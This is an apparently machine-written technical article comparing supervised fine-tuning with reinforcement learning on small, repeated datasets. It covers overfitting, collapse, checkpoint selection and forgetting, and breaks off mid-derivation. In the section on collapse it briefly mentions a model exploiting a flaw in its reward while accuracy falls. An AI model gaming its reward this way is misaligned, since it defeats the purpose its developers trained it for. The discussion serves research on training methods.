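# Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning on Small Datasets: Overfitting and Stability as Training Lengthens

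## What do the two methods do with the same small dataset?

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers usually adapt it to particular tasks with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL), or both. In SFT, the model trains on existing written answers. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods can work from a small set of labelled examples, sometimes a few hundred or fewer, but training then has to go over the same examples many times. A common claim is that SFT overfits from this repetition because the model can memorize a fixed text, while RL stays stable for much longer because it keeps training on newly sampled answers. Whether this is true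 depends a good deal on what each method takes from the dataset and on what a study measures afterwards.

### Two ways to update one model

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, a model with weights $\theta$ gives the whole answer the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}),$$

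where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the model in this role as a policy, a term from RL: the text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action. Both methods change $\theta$ so that some answers gain probability. They differ in which answers, and in how strongly each one counts.

SFT takes a target answer $y^*$ from the dataset and minimizes the loss

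$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

A target token adds 0 to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is one half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. Training lowers the sum by making every target token more likely, given the target tokens before it. The loss doesn't measure whether the answer is correct or whether a differently worded answer would have been just as good.

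RL maximizes the average reward $J(\theta)$ of answers that the model samples itself. In REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ (r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ from the current model. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and the baseline $b$ is roughly the expected reward on that prompt. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* explains the product as a direction times a score, where a positive score makes the sampled answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

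*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two gradients, leaving out the baseline, and shows that both contain the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. SFT applies this factor to a supplied answer, always with weight one, while RL applies it to the model's own sample, with a weight that depends on how well that sample did.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. For $K$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

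$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r + \delta},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group, $s_r$ the standard deviation, and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of the answer receives the same advantage. Suppose that two of eight answers are correct and that rewards are 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Some versions leave out the division, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) does, and the same group would then give +0.75 and −0.25.

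If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens often. In *Credit Where It Matters* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted each of 1,376 computer-terminal tasks four times, and 61% of the tasks produced four identical rewards.

The full GRPO objective, which training maximizes, adds two brakes. The first limits how much token $t$ of answer $i$ can contribute:

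$$c_{i,t} = \min\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\; A_i\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\big).$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer, then over the $K$ answers in the group. If $C$ stands for the result, the objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ often 0.2. Once the ratio for a token in a good answer exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, that token stops adding to the gradient until the next round of sampling. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference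 model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04, while Li and colleagues dropped the penalty. With only one update per round of sampling, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect. The update then reduces to the policy gradient above with $A_i$ as the score, plus any KL penalty.

### Two kinds of label

In this literature, "data" can mean labelled problems with full worked solutions or labelled problems with only a final answer that a program can check.

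SFT on reasoning needs the worked solution. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the target as $y = [r; a]$, where $r$ is a chain of thought (not a reward) and $a$ is the answer that follows it. SFT can also use bare answers as targets, but then the loss includes no reasoning tokens. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares the two kinds of target on mathematics problems in Bangla.

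RL needs only the short label. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for RL in which a program compares the model's answer with the known one and returns a fixed reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The model generates its own reasoning, which may be good or bad, and the reward depends only on the final answer.

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the same physics problems for both SFT and RL. The answer to each problem is a short Python function. A grader runs the function, typically on five inputs, and compares the outputs with those of a reference solution. The RL run on a 7-billion-parameter model used only the problems and this grader. SFT required full reasoning traces, so the team had three other models attempt every problem five times and kept the attempts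 that reached the correct result.

The SFT results depended heavily on the source of those traces. On held-out problems from the easiest set, the untrained model solved 39.4%, and RL raised this to 54.1%. SFT raised it to 58.4% with traces from one teacher model but only to 47.3% with traces from another, so the choice of teacher determined which method scored higher on this test. Even when a study trains both methods on the same problems, the SFT run also receives a large amount of text that the RL run does not, and the quality and style of that text affect the result.

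### One hundred problems, eight epochs

Suppose SFT and GRPO each train on the same 100 problems, labeled for both methods, for eight epochs (passes over the dataset) in batches of 20 prompts. Each epoch has five batches, so SFT makes 40 updates, all on the same 100 target texts. GRPO with eight rollouts (complete sampled answers) per prompt runs 40 rounds. Each round produces 160 answers, for a total of 6,400, or 64 per problem.

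| | SFT | GRPO, 8 rollouts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Label it needs | full worked solution | checkable final answer |
| Updates or rounds in 8 epochs | 40 | 40 |
| Answers it trains on | 100 | 6,400 |
| Epochs in which each answer appears | 8 | 1 |
| Who writes the answers | a person or another model, as a rule | the model in training |

SFT and RL repeat the prompts equally often, but in RL the updated model generates new answers at each epoch, as *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out. Woodward and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the GRPO update is SFT on the model's own correct answers combined with training that makes its wrong answers less likely.

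The figure of 6,400 somewhat overstates the variety, because a model whose outputs have become very predictable gives nearly the same answer each time, and groups in which every answer gets the same reward drop out of the update. Step counts are also hard to compare across papers, since GRPO allows several weight updates per round of sampling, and some papers count rounds while others count updates. Two runs with the same number of steps can therefore process very different amounts of text.

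Real runs follow much the same pattern. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, ran SFT on 579 solutions for 140 updates of 32 examples each, so the model saw each solution 7.7 times on average. Li and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of four tasks per update over 150 updates, for a total of 4,800 attempts. In their RL run, Woodward and colleagues drew 32 answers to each of four prompts per step, so by step 2,200 the model had trained on roughly 280,000 of its own answers.

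### What studies measure afterwards

"Overfits" and "generalizes" can refer to at least four measurements. One is validation loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to target solutions it did not train on. The classic sign of overfitting in SFT is that validation loss starts to rise while training loss keeps falling. Validation loss is little help in comparing SFT with RL, because a dataset with only final answers has no target solutions on which to compute it.

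Accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind is closer to what most users care about, and it can keep improving after validation loss starts to rise. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) fine-tuned a small text classifier on a limited labelled set. Validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, but macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, peaked at epoch 15. Similarly, when Woodward and colleagues trained a reasoning model with SFT, the run showed signs of overtraining from about step 100, yet accuracy on held-out problems rose from 44.6% to 58.4% over the rest of the run.

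*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) offers an explanation, though it comes from pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Loss depends on the absolute probability of the correct answer, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on whether the correct option ranks above the others. In those experiments, the gap between the options kept widening after validation loss had begun to rise. A question on which the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.001 adds about as much loss as ten questions at 0.5, but it counts as only one wrong answer. A model that grows overconfident can therefore get more questions right even as a few confident mistakes raise its loss. The usual practice of keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the lowest validation loss, which *MathShikkha* follows, may stop training too early if the goal is accuracy.

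A third measurement is accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, which differ from the training tasks in instructions, difficulty or subject. The method that does better on held-out problems can do worse on OOD tasks. In the physics experiment, SFT beat RL by 4.3 points on held-out problems from the dataset used for training. On problems adapted from research papers in theoretical physics, RL raised accuracy from 19.1% to 25.0%, while SFT raised it only to 19.5%. Findings also differ on how OOD accuracy changes during SFT. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which it first falls and then recovers, and another in which it rises and then declines. They suggest that the choice of test tasks may explain the difference.

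The fourth is retention, or how much of its older abilities the model keeps. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT and RL at similar performance on a new task and found that RL preserved prior abilities significantly better. Such damage may not show when training ends. In Sheikh's experiment, which did not include RL, one model trained on 579 solutions about eight times each and another trained on 4,480 solutions once each. Both solved about 95% of held-out competition problems. After one epoch of further training on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics, the first model's score fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the second's stayed the same. The drop occurred when the further training continued to update the same LoRA adapter, the small set of added matrices that held the earlier training. It did not occur within that epoch when the further training used a new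 adapter.

### Overfitting, collapse and the choice of checkpoint

A model overfits when its scores on the training problems keep improving while its scores on new problems stall or fall. RL can overfit too. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a run of 20 epochs on a standard set of competition mathematics problems. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while validation accuracy levelled off at around 72%. This is a mild form of overfitting because validation accuracy stalled rather than fell. The comparison is with an earlier point in the same run, not with SFT.

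In a collapse, training itself breaks down, and the training score falls along with everything else. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports abrupt falls in reward when GRPO trains models to use search tools over several turns, often after a period of slower decline. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) attributes a similar sudden drop in accuracy to continued training that leaves the model with fewer and fewer usable strategies, until too few remain for the task. The training curve usually distinguishes collapse from overfitting. A healthy training reward alongside falling test accuracy suggests overfitting, or a flaw in the reward that the model has learned to exploit. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book by Verma (2026), mentions one run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

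Either failure can be missing from a results table that reports each run's best checkpoint. Li and colleagues score every method at the checkpoint with the highest validation success, and they note that a baseline which deteriorates late can still be compared at an earlier, better point. Their GRPO baseline lost much of its earlier gain in training reward, and its gradient was exactly zero on 43 of the last 45 updates, so it had stopped learning. The benchmark scores alone don't show this. Selecting checkpoints by validation score is sensible for finding the best model, but it removes the evidence of how long a method stays stable.

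A run's best checkpoint can score far above its final ones. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots rather than language models, runs of one method on the task of closing a dishwasher peaked at 97.0% success on average, but averaged 27.2% over the last five checkpoints. Part of any such gap is luck, because the highest of many noisy scores lies above the true rate. If a model's true success rate stayed at 50% and a study tested 20 checkpoints with 100 independent trials each, the best checkpoint would score about 59%. Small test sets make this worse, and Verma describes results on 36 samples that changed order when the test set grew to 500. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports the best checkpoint's score alongside an average over ten consecutive checkpoints, so readers can see both the peak and how well it held.

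Comparisons of SFT with RL sometimes choose the checkpoint differently for each method. Woodward and colleagues evaluated the last checkpoint of their SFT run, after finding that ten epochs did no better than five, but for RL they used the checkpoint that scored best on validation problems, at step 2,200. This may have slightly raised RL's score on those problems, but SFT still scored higher. The final scores also don't show whether the RL model would have stayed as accurate if training had continued.

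## Why does supervised fine-tuning overfit when a small dataset is repeated?

SFT trains on the same target answers in every epoch, and the loss falls whenever the model assigns them higher probability. In the first epoch, the model mostly learns what the examples have in common, such as the answer format or the method for one kind of problem. In later epochs, it increasingly learns details specific to each example, including arbitrary choices of wording.

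### The loss always rewards more confidence

At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_j$ into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trace overfitting on reasoning tasks to the gradient of the SFT loss, also called cross-entropy, with respect to these logits. If $y$ is the target token, the gradient is

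$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}\{j = y\},$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. Training moves each logit against its gradient. The target's logit therefore rises in proportion to $1 - p_y$, and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's own probability. At a target probability of 0.5, the upward push is 0.5. At 0.99 it is 0.01, and at 0.999 it is 0.001. Softmax gives a token a probability of exactly 1 only if its logit is infinitely far above the rest, so the push shrinks but never reaches zero.

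Supervised fine-tuning overfits a small, repeated dataset because almost every context in it has only one recorded continuation, and the loss is lowest when the model is certain of that continuation. Contexts rarely recur because the preceding text is almost always unique a few tokens into a worked solution. One pass moves the model only a little way toward certainty, but many passes can take it nearly all the way. If a large dataset instead contained one context many times, followed by token A in 70% of cases and token B in 30%, the average gradient on A's logit would be $p_A - 0.7$. This gradient is zero when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, so training with the same loss would settle on the true frequencies.

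*Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) describes training a small model with LoRA on a few hundred mathematics problems for 1,000 iterations. By the end, training loss had fallen to 0.004, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.996 on each target token. Validation loss fell from 0.928 to a minimum of 0.374 at iteration 200, then climbed to 0.826, undoing about four fifths of the improvement.

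A model can also overfit to targets it wrote itself. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each of 164 programming problems. The model saw its earlier attempts while writing each new one, so the solutions were more varied than its usual output. They then ran SFT on the 820 solutions as a fixed set. Validation loss fell from 0.409 after one epoch to 0.389 after two, then rose to 0.444 after three and 0.501 after five as the model overfit.

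### Why loss can rise while accuracy holds

Return to the context in which A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match those frequencies, has an expected loss of

$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.61 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A model that puts 99% on A has an expected loss of $-0.7 \ln 0.99 - 0.3 \ln 0.01 \approx 1.39$. Its loss has more than doubled, but both models rank A first and are right 70% of the time when they choose the likelier option. Accuracy suffers only if the model becomes certain of the wrong one, for instance because the single training example happened to contain B.

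| Model's probabilities | Expected loss | Accuracy of top choice | Accuracy of one random sample | Right at least once in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.61 | 70% | 58% | 99% |
| 99% A, 1% B | 1.39 | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| 1% A, 99% B | 3.23 | 30% | 30% | 37% |

Overfitting can therefore raise validation loss before accuracy falls, or without accuracy ever falling. In the second row, a single random sample is even more likely to be right than in the first, because the overconfident model seldom picks the less likely answer. The drawback appears only over repeated attempts, where the model keeps giving the same answer in the 30% of cases that need the other one.

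*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes SFT of InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, a sign of overfitting, but more epochs improved both human preference ratings and the score from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. OpenAI chose the final SFT checkpoint by that score rather than by validation loss. These results compare shorter and longer SFT, not SFT and RL.

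Later work has found the same split on other tasks. Ruan and colleagues call it over-memorization. In their smallest experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 300 graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell from 4.8 to 4.5 on the held-out questions by epoch 2 and then rose to 40.5 by epoch 10. Accuracy rose from 5.4% before training to 21.6% at epoch 2 and 25.0% at epoch 10. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The stable accuracy shows that the model hadn't got worse at picking an option, but not that it could solve the problems. Their mathematics results are more convincing, since test accuracy stayed above 70% while perplexity climbed to 16. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports a similar result for a classifier. Across 20 training runs, validation loss was lowest at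 epochs 4 and 5, while F1, a score based on which labels the classifier assigns, kept improving slightly until about epoch 7.

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems, using only the final answers as targets. Over four epochs, the chance that one sampled answer was right rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the chance that at least one of 256 samples was right fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model had become steadily more confident in its first-choice answers, many of which were wrong.

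Rising validation loss can also predict problems later in training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) repeated SFT data for several epochs and then applied GRPO. Accuracy after SFT kept improving with repetition, but the models with higher validation loss gained less from GRPO. This may be because GRPO learns only from differences between the answers to one prompt, and an overconfident model's answers differ less.

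### Epochs and fresh data on four business tasks

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured the effect of the number of epochs, using data from four customers of Baseten, the AI infrastructure company where they work. They call the tasks support, leasing, security and docs. The target answers average about 170 tokens on support and 3,000 on docs. Each task has its own evaluation, built with the customer, in which a language model grades the outputs. The support score is the share of answers that follow the instructions, and the leasing score is the share without a critical error.

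A model wrote the training answers by drafting an output and revising it with the evaluator's feedback until it passed. This removes most contradictory or mistaken targets, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain the overfitting. However, the data was built to pass the same evaluator that later scored the trained models, so O'Neill and colleagues added IFEval, a public test of general instruction following.

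The main sweep used 5,000 examples per task. It included Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each trained both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, as well as the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Each run lasted one, two, four or eight epochs and had its own complete learning-rate schedule, so the two-epoch model was not a snapshot from the eight-epoch run.

In every combination of model, tuning method and task, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose through the eighth. On the harder tasks it ended 40% to 120% above the minimum. The judged task scores nevertheless held steady or rose through eight epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have produced models that the judge rated no better than the eight-epoch ones. O'Neill and colleagues don't count any rise in scores as a reliable gain from longer training, and the judge's link to the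 training data is another reason for caution.

General instruction following declined more clearly. IFEval accuracy fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations, most steeply on tasks that rely heavily on instructions. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on the support data, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. On the extraction tasks, IFEval accuracy was already low and stayed flat. Over the whole study, fine-tuning itself caused most of the decline, and extra epochs added to it.

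Models trained with LoRA lost about as much instruction-following ability as fully fine-tuned models, although they matched or beat them on the trained tasks. LoRA's lead was clear on leasing, but the difference on support was within noise. Eight epochs of training raised the score on the trained task by 0.32 to 0.66 for docs, support and security, and hardly at all for leasing, where the untuned models already did well. The average score on the other three tasks fell in every case, by 0.05 to 0.44.

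One response to overfitting after two epochs is to collect more data and train for longer. The team tested this in a follow-up with 10,000 and 15,000 examples on leasing, docs and security, using LoRA on the two 8-billion-parameter models. They compared runs that processed the same total number of examples, such as two passes over 10,000 examples and four passes over 5,000. The larger set gave lower validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss again in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average.

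Adding new examples lowered validation loss but did not make longer training worthwhile. At both 10,000 and 15,000 examples, four epochs always gave a higher validation loss than the better of one and two epochs. For five of the six pairs of model and task, the best result came from two epochs on 15,000 examples. General ability usually declined with longer training. Instruction-following scores fell between one and four epochs in 10 of 12 cases, by an average of 0.15, though each score is based on only 50 prompts.

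The study has no RL runs, so it doesn't show whether RL could have trained for longer on the same tasks before performance fell. Its two-epoch limit also depends partly on its learning rates. The team chose the rates that gave the lowest validation loss after one epoch, which favours rates that fit the data quickly and probably makes the limit come earlier. In *EvoLM* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 examples plateaued later. Its scores on problems like the training ones rose until about eight epochs, while its scores on other kinds of problem did not necessarily improve and could fall.

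### Sets of tens to hundreds of examples

Many fine-tuning projects have far fewer than five thousand examples. In the experiments above that used a few hundred, validation loss started rising early, at epoch 2 for the 300 science questions and at iteration 200 for the mathematics problems. Fithian and colleagues also tested whether the extra epochs affected results on their 820 solutions. The share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts was 95.7% after one epoch, 96.3% after two and 95.5% after three. The model with the lowest validation loss scored best, but a difference of less than one percentage point over 164 problems is too small to mean much.

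The task score itself sometimes falls. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models were fine-tuned to grade short written answers. Six epochs gave a large gain over the untuned model, though F1 was still only 0.408, and performance began to decline at nine epochs. A model has fewer ways to reach the right result in grading than in mathematics, which may be why memorization harmed accuracy sooner.

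With very few examples, it is also hard to tell when overfitting begins. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) covers 30 tasks with training sets of 50 to 5,000 examples, and selects the model with the lowest validation loss from each run. To keep conditions realistic, the validation set is at most a fifth the size of the training set, so a training set of 50 leaves at most ten examples for deciding when to stop. At the study's batch size of 32, its limit of 500 steps would allow 320 passes over the 50 training examples, so a poor stopping decision could matter a great deal.

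When a dataset is very small, a fixed number of epochs chosen from experience with similar data may work better than a stopping rule based on the dataset itself. In *Practical Fine-Tuning of Autoregressive Models on Limited Handwritten Texts* (2025), a text-recognition model adapts to one person's handwriting from a few labelled lines. The best number of epochs was very similar across writers. For the smallest sets, stopping after a fixed number worked better than rules based on the new writer's own data. From 64 lines upward, the choice of rule made almost no difference.

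Accuracy on a small dataset can also decline for reasons other than repetition. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) varied the number of question-and-answer examples from 60 to 1,920, rather than the number of epochs. For Llama-3 models, accuracy peaked at 240 examples and often fell as more were added. With 1,920 examples, the result depended heavily on how well the model already knew the facts in them. O'Neill and colleagues found that fresh examples help, but they added carefully checked examples of one task and measured loss on more examples of that task. New facts that a model barely knows may disturb what it learned in pretraining.

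Other results suggest that many repetitions can be harmless or even useful. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the fine-tuning data could be repeated up to 64 times before models overfit, in all the subject areas tested. Those models had been pretrained for fewer than 1,000 steps, so they probably had far more left to learn from each example than a fully trained model would. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training for many epochs on long reasoning traces raises accuracy even as validation loss climbs.

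### Learning rate, number of updates and model size

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, so a higher rate leads to memorization in fewer epochs. Ruan and colleagues compared five rates on mathematics data with LoRA. At the higher rates, test perplexity fell and then rose within ten epochs, while at 0.00002 it stayed fairly low. When they extended training at that rate to 20 epochs, perplexity reached about the level seen at a rate ten times higher, so lowering the rate had delayed over-memorization but not prevented it. Full fine-tuning reached the turning point sooner than LoRA in these experiments, at around epoch 3, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of weights it changes.

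A lower learning rate may preserve more of a model's general abilities, even when the model fits the fine-tuning data equally well. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared models at the same training loss and found that those trained at higher rates had lost more of these abilities. They then examined single updates to one of the models. As the step grew larger, the change in the model's internal representations grew roughly in proportion, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly, so larger steps caused more change for each unit of loss they removed. O'Neill and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs with a constant learning rate. Validation loss was almost the same as with the usual decaying rate, at 0.13 against 0.14, but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 rather than 0.39.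 This was a single run, but it suggests that only part of the damage they found came from repeating the examples, and part came from keeping the learning rate high.

Counting epochs can also mislead when datasets differ in size. When Fithian and colleagues halved the number of problems, the lowest validation loss came later, at epoch 3 instead of 2 on one benchmark and at epoch 2 instead of 1 on another. But each epoch had half as many updates, so the lowest loss came after the same or nearly the same number of updates. For long training, however, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for a form of linear regression that the benefit of repetition levels off after more epochs on larger datasets, at a point that grows with the logarithm of their size. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best number of epochs barely changed between 5,000 and 15,000 examples, but that range is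 too narrow to expect much of a logarithmic effect.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models overfit faster. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and found that the larger ones began with lower test perplexity but overfitted faster. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pretraining, where each additional epoch does more damage than the one before and the penalty grows faster than the ratio of model size to unique data. O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the same 5,000 examples. After reaching its minimum, validation loss rose faster in the 1.7-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter ones. They suggest that the smaller model learns all it usefully can from the data sooner. The two fine-tuning studies used different tasks and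 model generations, and their size ranges barely overlap, so neither gives a general rule for how soon a large model will overfit.

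## Why can reinforcement learning reuse the same examples for longer?

RL and SFT both reuse the same prompts in every epoch, so any extra tolerance for repetition in RL must come from how it trains on them. Researchers have proposed four explanations: updates shrink as the model solves its training problems, each pass trains on new answers, a pass-or-fail reward carries little information to memorize, and training on its own answers keeps the model close to where it started. All four could be true at once. The last has by far the most experimental support, but those experiments mostly measure forgetting rather than overfitting.

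### The update fades when a problem is solved

If rewards are 1 or 0 and a share $p$ of the answers in a GRPO group is correct, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
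| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

As the model improves, the advantages within a mixed group hardly shrink, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, but fewer groups are mixed. A model that solves a problem half the time gets identical rewards on all eight attempts in less than 1% of groups. This rises to 43% of groups at a success rate of 90%, and to 92% at a success rate of 99%. In versions of GRPO without the division, the advantages within mixed groups shrink as well. Their average size is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of correct answers in the group, which gives 0.50 with four correct answers and 0.22 with seven.

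The RL update reaches zero when every sampled answer is correct, even if the answers differ in wording and method, so further training on a solved problem does not push the model to repeat one answer. The SFT update approaches zero only as the model becomes certain of one particular text.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute RL's milder side effects to this selectivity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on seven question-answering tasks, one after another. After the last task, the SFT model averaged 54.0% across all seven and had lost an average of 10.4 points from its best score on each. The GRPO model averaged 60.0% and had lost 2.3 points. To test their explanation, they sorted training examples by whether the starting model had solved them at least once in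 several attempts. Training on the solved examples went smoothly, but with the same number of unsolved ones, accuracy rose at first and then declined.

With a pure pass-or-fail reward, a group of eight wrong answers would have produced no update. But Lai and colleagues gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. If two of eight wrong answers are properly formatted, those two get advantages of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, the same as if the two had been right, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the reward difference. This may partly explain why the unsolved examples eventually did harm. But when the team filtered them out, leaving about half the data, average accuracy fell to 57.5% and the loss on earlier tasks rose to 4.5 points. Some of the discarded problems would probably have become solvable during training.

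Even when the advantage on a solved problem vanishes, the model's behaviour on that problem can still change, because updates from other prompts change the same weights and any KL penalty still applies. If nearly every group has identical rewards, a run can look stable only because the model has stopped learning.

### Each pass trains on new answers

Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem begin by defining a variable, half begin by drawing a table, and both kinds are right equally often. Both openings then have an average advantage of zero, so over many rollouts the updates that raise and lower their probabilities cancel. In SFT, if the one recorded solution begins by defining a variable, every epoch makes that opening more likely. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* argues more generally that, as the model resamples, features that correlate with reward accumulate and unrelated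 variation cancels, whereas a demonstration has no reward attached to separate its useful features from its incidental ones.

The cancellation holds only on average. In a single group of eight, one opening will often score higher by chance, and the update will make the model slightly more likely to sample it again. The model's outputs can therefore still narrow towards arbitrary habits during RL, though no fixed text determines which ones.

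*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests whether new answers help when the loss contains no reward. The aim was to shorten a model's reasoning without losing accuracy. One run was "on-policy", meaning that it continually resampled its training answers from the current model. A comparison run applied the same SFT loss to a fixed dataset for one epoch at a time, over seven iterations that matched 350 on-policy steps. The on-policy run quickly shortened the answers and kept its accuracy, while the comparison run shortened them only modestly and lost substantial accuracy. Both runs used the same kind of loss, so the source of the answers probably caused the difference.

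A model's own answers don't give the same protection against overfitting once they become a fixed training set. In the experiment by Fithian and colleagues, a model overfitted to 820 of its own solutions after two epochs.

Resampling makes it hard to memorize a full response, but the model can still memorize a short final answer, because each prompt's correct answer stays the same. For example, a model could learn that the answer to a certain problem is 204, write different reasoning towards it on each pass, and earn full reward every time.

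### A pass or fail carries little information

The information argument comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the researcher John Schulman. It set out to explain why LoRA, even with very few trained weights, matched full fine-tuning in RL, and it didn't address overfitting. In REINFORCE, the update $G$ is a direction, $S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, multiplied by an advantage $A$. The direction depends only on the model and the answer it sampled. Whatever the update contains about the unknown reward function $R$ must therefore come through the advantage, so

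$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A).$$

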